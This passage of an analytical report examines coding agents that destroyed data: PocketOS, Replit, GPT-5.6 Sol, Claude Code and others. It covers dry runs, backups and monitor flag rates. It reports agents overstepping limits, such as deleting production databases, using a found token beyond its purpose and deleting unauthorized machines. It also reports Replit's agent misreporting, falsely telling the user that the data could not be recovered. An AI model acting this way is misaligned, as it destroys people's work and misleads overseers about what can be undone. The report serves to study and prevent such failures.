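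The agent can also use read-only commands to see what it is about to destroy. `git clean --dry-run` lists the files that `git clean` would remove, without deleting them. The dry run should use the same options as the real command, because without `-x` it omits the ignored files that `-x` would delete. A hard reset has no dry-run option, but `git diff HEAD` shows the changes to tracked files that a reset to the last commit would discard.

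It is often easier to make a new backup than to establish that an old one works. In the running example, the agent could:

1. run `git stash create`, which stores the edits to tracked files as a commit and prints its ID, without changing the working tree
2. create a branch called `agent-backup` at that ID, so that a cleanup keeps the commit
3. copy `seed.sql` to a folder outside the project, because `git stash create` omits untracked files
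4. compare both copies with the originals

This backup is new, covers the right files and survives both the hard reset and the clean. It wouldn't survive deletion of the project folder, because the branch is stored in that folder's `.git` directory. Git's manual also describes `git stash export`, which turns stashes into commits that the developer can push to another machine. An agent should ask before pushing them, because unfinished code may contain passwords.

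### Whether agents check, and whether backups make them bolder

An agent that can run all these checks may still not run them. OpenAI's scores for avoiding destructive actions don't measure whether a model looked for another copy first, and Waghmare and Sufi's counts of approval requests don't measure whether an agent would check on its own that an action can be undone.

A test that did isolate it could give an agent the same cleanup request in four copies of a project. The developer would allow the agent to delete files it judged disposable, and the copies would differ only in their backups:

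| Backup in the project | Result of a check |
|---|---|
| None | The data is not recoverable |
| A complete copy from today, stored elsewhere | The data is probably recoverable |
| A copy from last month | Recent work is not recoverable |
| A complete copy inside the folder the agent may delete | The data is not recoverable if the agent deletes the folder |

The researchers would record which files the agent read before it deleted anything, as well as what it deleted. An agent that checked would treat the second project differently from the other three. If, to use invented figures, an agent deleted valuable data in 5% of runs with no backup but 40% of runs with last month's copy, seeing the backup would have made it more willing to delete, even though the copy didn't protect the recent work.

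When the developer has allowed an action, an agent can take it more readily if there is a working backup. But it is a mistake to do so because of a backup the agent hasn't checked. OpenAI suggests a prompt under which reversible tasks need no permission, which makes this mistake more dangerous. A model that follows the prompt and wrongly believes that last night's backup includes `seed.sql` has a reason to delete the file without asking.

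Some indirect evidence suggests that checkpoints lead people to supervise agents less. The main example in Anthropic's guide for builders turns on checkpoints and also selects a permission mode that approves the agent's file edits without a prompt. This is reasonable for edits, which the checkpoint covers, but extending automatic approval to shell commands is risky because a rewind can't undo most of the changes they make. The example shows how one maker combines the two settings. It doesn't show how a model behaves when it knows that a checkpoint exists.

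## Case reports of deletions by coding agents

An agent can delete something valuable because it is wrong about what the developer wants, what its command will touch, or whether anyone can restore the data. In the running example, suppose the developer types "tidy up when you're done" and then finds that `seed.sql` is gone. The agent may have inferred that the developer considered the file clutter. It may have run a command meant only for its own scratch folder in the wrong place. Or it may have recognized that the file could matter and deleted it anyway, assuming that Git had a copy.

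Each mistake needs a different check. Asking the developer would correct the mistake about intent. Listing the files that the command will delete would reveal the wrong target, and searching Git for the copy would show that it has none.

Most public evidence about deletions comes from the people who lost the data. They know what they asked for and what disappeared, but they often learn the reason only from the agent's later explanation. A log of the commands that ran is much better evidence than that explanation.

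### PocketOS and the staging credential

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. The main source is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by PocketOS's founder, Crane, who says that a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider, deleted both the database and its volume-level backups.

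A summary on the website Bubbles gives the order of events. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. This required a token, a string that works as a password for programs, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed the agent to delete production volumes. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

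The credential mismatch was evidence that something in staging needed fixing, but not that anybody wanted a volume deleted. The token was incidental state, since it would have been in that file whatever the developer wanted from the staging task. Although the agent could use the token, its presence wasn't evidence that the agent was allowed to.

The agent presumably believed that the volume belonged only to staging. It could have checked with Railway which environment the volume served, or stopped at the mismatch and asked the developer for working credentials. We can't be certain what the agent believed, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some details come from the chatbot itself.

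Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the agent's call deleted them too. An agent that had confirmed only that backups existed would have missed this. PocketOS had an older backup elsewhere, but it lacked the recent data. Tom's Hardware initially reported that months of records were lost.

According to a later report in Tom's Hardware, Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, by April 27, two days after Crane's post. Railway also broadened its existing policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, which evidently had not covered this call. The recovery depended on what Railway could do inside its own systems, so neither Crane nor the agent could have counted on it.

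### 48,218 files behind folder links

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, the developer had asked the agent to repair software for analyzing historical stock-options data, with careful instructions to copy the relevant files, work on the copies, test them and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went smoothly. In the last one, the agent had to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

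TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* explains that the project's own program, `build_mirror.py`, couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to clear out the old one. The mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that open onto the contents of other folders. These junctions pointed back to the live project. The script followed them and deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the mirror.

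Accounts differ on why the script followed the junctions. One of the TechRadar articles says the script protected linked folders only at the top level. The Czech report *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, from Centrum.cz, says it guarded against symbolic links, which are a different kind of pointer from junctions. In both accounts, the agent recognized that links were dangerous but wrongly believed its script handled them.

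The agent seems to have understood what the developer wanted. If it had asked for permission to delete the old mirror, the developer would probably have agreed and lost the same files. A dry run would have been more useful, because the agent could have counted the files its script was about to delete and compared the total with the 7,332 in the mirror. The total would have been more than seven times too high, which would have revealed the mistake. The agent could also have renamed the old mirror and built the new one beside it, without deleting anything.

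Git could not restore the files because the script had also deleted the stored objects, branches and reflog from the project's `.git` folder. The index, the file where Git records the staging area, survived and still listed 7,221 paths, according to Centrum.cz, but it doesn't contain the text of the files.

Reddit users told the developer to push to GitHub, and the developer admitted to not having used it properly. The script deleted 48,218 files, and if Git tracked 7,221, as the surviving index suggests, a copy on GitHub could have restored only those. Some of the rest were Git's own objects, and the others were probably untracked or ignored files, perhaps including the options data. Restoring the untracked and ignored files would have required a backup of the whole folder.

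Commenters also suggested recovery software and Windows shadow copies, but neither TechRadar article reports that the developer got anything back. All three news reports are based on one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted, so their agreement on the numbers is not independent confirmation.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the home folder

Three developers reported deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, soon after its release (Vaughan, 2026, *The Agentic Blast Radius*). Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, said the model had deleted nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos said it had destroyed a production database after deciding, unprompted, to run "destructive integration tests". Joey Kudish said it had deleted files it should not have touched. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the agent had already completed Kudish's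 task correctly when it began a cleanup.

OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports, and Willison (2026) quotes the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, a lead developer of Codex. In most cases, the user had turned on full access mode and was running Codex without its sandbox, which limits the files that commands can change. The user had also left off auto review, which checks for and rejects high-risk actions. The model tried to redefine `HOME` as a temporary folder and deleted the user's real home folder by mistake.

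`HOME` is a setting that tells programs where the user's personal folder is. Redefining it during a test keeps the test from changing the user's own settings. Sottiaux's statement doesn't give the exact commands, but the mistake could happen like this:

1. The agent sets `HOME` to a new temporary folder and runs a test, all in one command.
2. The command finishes, and the new value of `HOME` disappears with it.
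3. The agent runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` as a separate command, meaning to delete the temporary folder.
4. `HOME` now refers to the real home folder again, so the command deletes that.

The developer's wishes are clear here, since nobody wants a cleanup to delete their home folder. Printing the path before deleting it would have exposed the error. Renascence, summarizing an August article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI has since made Codex verify the target of every deletion command. OpenAI also removed a way for users to turn on full access by accident.

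OpenAI's explanation would fit Shumer's report, but not obviously the other two. Deleting a home folder doesn't normally destroy a production database. The it-daily article *Directory Change Triggered Failure* presents Lemos's report together with OpenAI's explanation, so readers could easily assume that the explanation accounts for the report. Lemos's agent apparently knew that its tests were destructive. It may have believed that it was connected to a test database, or that Lemos wanted the tests run regardless, but it's unclear from the public accounts which.

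Vaughan notes that none of the reported deletions happened with Codex's sandbox or approval prompts active. A sandbox therefore probably protects a home folder well. It would protect `seed.sql` less, because that file is inside the project.

Other agents have deleted home folders too. In December 2025, Claude Code ran a command to delete three project folders and, at the end of the list, `~/`, which is shorthand for the home folder. The command deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation, which was based on a log that contained the command. Anyone with the log can check that explanation, unlike a model's account of its own reasoning.

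In another case, a developer asked for a script to remove the files that agents leave in the temporary folder `/tmp`. According to the Ukrainian report *Штучний інтелект Claude випадково знищив 700 гігабайтів даних на ПК розробника* (24tv.ua), Claude Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would refuse dangerous targets and correctly included the home folder among them. But it used the same variable for the test and the cleanup afterward, so the cleanup deleted the developer's 700 GB home folder and left `/tmp` untouched. The developer had no daily backup but recovered some of the data from Git, session logs and other records.

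Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* suggests that an automatic switch from a newer model to Opus 4.8 may have contributed to the deletion. This is a guess, since one run can't show whether the newer model would have avoided the error.

A path can also change between the agent and the operating system. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a Codex agent that tried to delete a small temporary folder and apparently deleted the whole workspace. The command passed through two Windows command-line programs, which may have dropped the folder's name. It ran for about 14 seconds before timing out, which is too long for deleting a small folder but doesn't prove that a dropped name caused the deletion.

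### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, and the deletion came during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code.

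These instructions were clear enough that the agent didn't need to infer from the workspace what Lemkin wanted. Its reason for deleting the database is unclear. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but this doesn't identify what it saw or what it thought the command would do.

The agent then misinformed Lemkin about recovery. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he says it told him that rollback did not support databases and that it had destroyed every version. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback includes database changes. The agent could have corrected its claim by reading that guide, and it could also have looked for an earlier checkpoint.

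Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which seems to conflict with his post. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin performed the rollback himself, against the agent's advice, so "manually" may mean only that the agent didn't do it.

A false claim that deleted data is gone can make the deletion permanent, because a developer who believes it may stop looking or may rebuild the project in a way that overwrites the surviving copy. After a loss, an agent should therefore report which recovery methods it tried and the result of each, or say that it hasn't tried any.

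Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed Lemkin's report that the agent had deleted production data. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation would protect production data whether an agent misread an instruction, ignored it or ran a command on the wrong database.

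### Local edits replaced by an older copy

An agent can destroy work without deleting a file, for instance by restoring `auth.py` to the last commit. This kind of loss can go unnoticed for longer than a missing folder.

yurukusa, in *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, collects three reports of uncommitted work destroyed by Git commands between April 25 and May 8, 2026. The users filed them independently on Claude Code's issue tracker, and they had different versions of the program and different operating systems. A fault in one version is therefore an unlikely explanation for all three. An agent in this position could have run `git status` and `git diff` first, and saved any edits it had not made.

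Such reports are still users' own diagnoses, which can be convincing but wrong. In March 2026, a user reported that Claude Code was resetting their project to the remote's version every 10 minutes, erasing uncommitted edits to tracked files. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) repeated the claim and called the evidence thorough. The evidence included more than 95 reflog entries at 10-minute intervals and a demonstration in which an edit disappeared at the expected time. The user had also checked which programs were accessing the repository and found only Claude Code.

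The user later withdrew the accusation. The cause was a tool they had built and left running for testing. Its settings pointed to the project folder, and it ran a hard reset there each time it checked the remote for changes.

The evidence correctly showed what was happening to the files and when, but not which program was responsible. Closing Claude Code for 10 minutes would have ruled it out, because the resets would have continued. Similarly, an agent that finds an unexpected change in `auth.py` can see what changed but not who or what changed it.

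### Which cases involve workspace evidence

When asked to clean up, an agent has to rely heavily on workspace evidence to work out which files the developer would miss. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user quotes a prompt that may have led Codex to delete a small folder outside the project. The prompt asked Codex to clean up "generated/source-control junk" and mentioned build output and local runtime files. To follow it, an agent has to judge which files a program generated and which a person wrote, and it might easily misclassify `seed.sql`.

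The table separates the cases by their most likely mistake. Several of these judgments are uncertain because the agent's reasoning is unknown.

| Case | Most likely mistake | Role of workspace evidence | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | What the deletion would touch | Some, because the agent treated a token it found as usable. Token permissions and backup storage mattered more | The founder's account, partly based on the agent's explanation |
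| 48,218 files | What the deletion would touch | Little. The cause was how the script handled folder links | One deleted Reddit post |
| Home folders and GPT-5.6 Sol | What the deletion would touch | Little. Full access removed the protection | OpenAI's statement about its own product |
| Lemos's database | Unclear | Unclear | One user's posts |
| Replit | Unclear for the deletion, then what could be restored | Little. The agent had clear instructions and access to production | Lemkin's posts, with the deletion confirmed by Replit |
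| Git commands in spring 2026 | What the developer wanted to keep | Large | Three users' diagnoses |
| Codex cleanup prompt | What the developer wanted removed | Large, though full access allowed the deletion outside the project | One user's guess about the cause |

None of these cases clearly shows an agent deleting data because it trusted a backup that didn't work. PocketOS had a backup that didn't work, but no account establishes that the agent thought about backups before it acted. Replit's agent misjudged recovery only after the deletion, when it was too pessimistic about whether the data could be recovered.

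OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a clearer case of an agent exceeding its instructions. A user told Sol to delete three specific virtual machines, and Sol deleted three others instead. The account is better evidence than an agent's confession because it comes from OpenAI's monitor, which read the session and summarized it. Sol not only chose the wrong machines but also acted without permission, since the user had authorized deleting only the three named.

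### How common these deletions are

Case reports can't show how often agents delete valuable data, because nobody counts the tasks that end without a loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that one task in a million destroys something valuable and developers run 5 million tasks a week. That would produce about five incidents a week, enough to keep the subject in the news, but a developer who ran 5,000 tasks a year would wait 200 years for one on average.

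Laboratory tests do count the harmless runs. But OpenAI's overwriting test used deliberately difficult tasks, so its failure rates, 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12% for GPT-5.5, are far too high as estimates for ordinary work.

OpenAI's simulations of its staff's coding sessions are closer to ordinary work. They predicted a rise in serious misbehavior for Sol similar in size to the one OpenAI saw when it monitored real use inside the company. In the card's text, OpenAI calls the absolute rates low without giving a number. It attributes part of the increase to Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and says that system prompts that stress persistence can make this worse. OpenAI advises users to supervise the model, particularly in long sessions.

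In the later simulations for GPT-6 Astra, Sol had 73 serious flags, or about one in 740 tasks. A developer who gave Sol 20 such tasks a day would see a flag about every 37 working days. Flagged deletions must be rarer, by an unknown amount, because the flags cover every kind of serious misbehavior. The monitor can also miss misbehavior.

Reports continued after OpenAI's fix for deletion targets. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol for wrecking the program that manages a Linux server's services, at a cost of more than $10,000. This is again one user's account, and it doesn't show whether such events have become more or less common.

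Large losses also get more publicity. Thousands of people will repeat the story of a company founder who lost a production database, while a developer who loses 20 minutes of edits to `auth.py` will probably retype them and may never learn what happened. Workspace evidence matters most for uncommitted edits, so the public record probably understates how often agents misread a workspace relative to how often they delete a database or a home folder.
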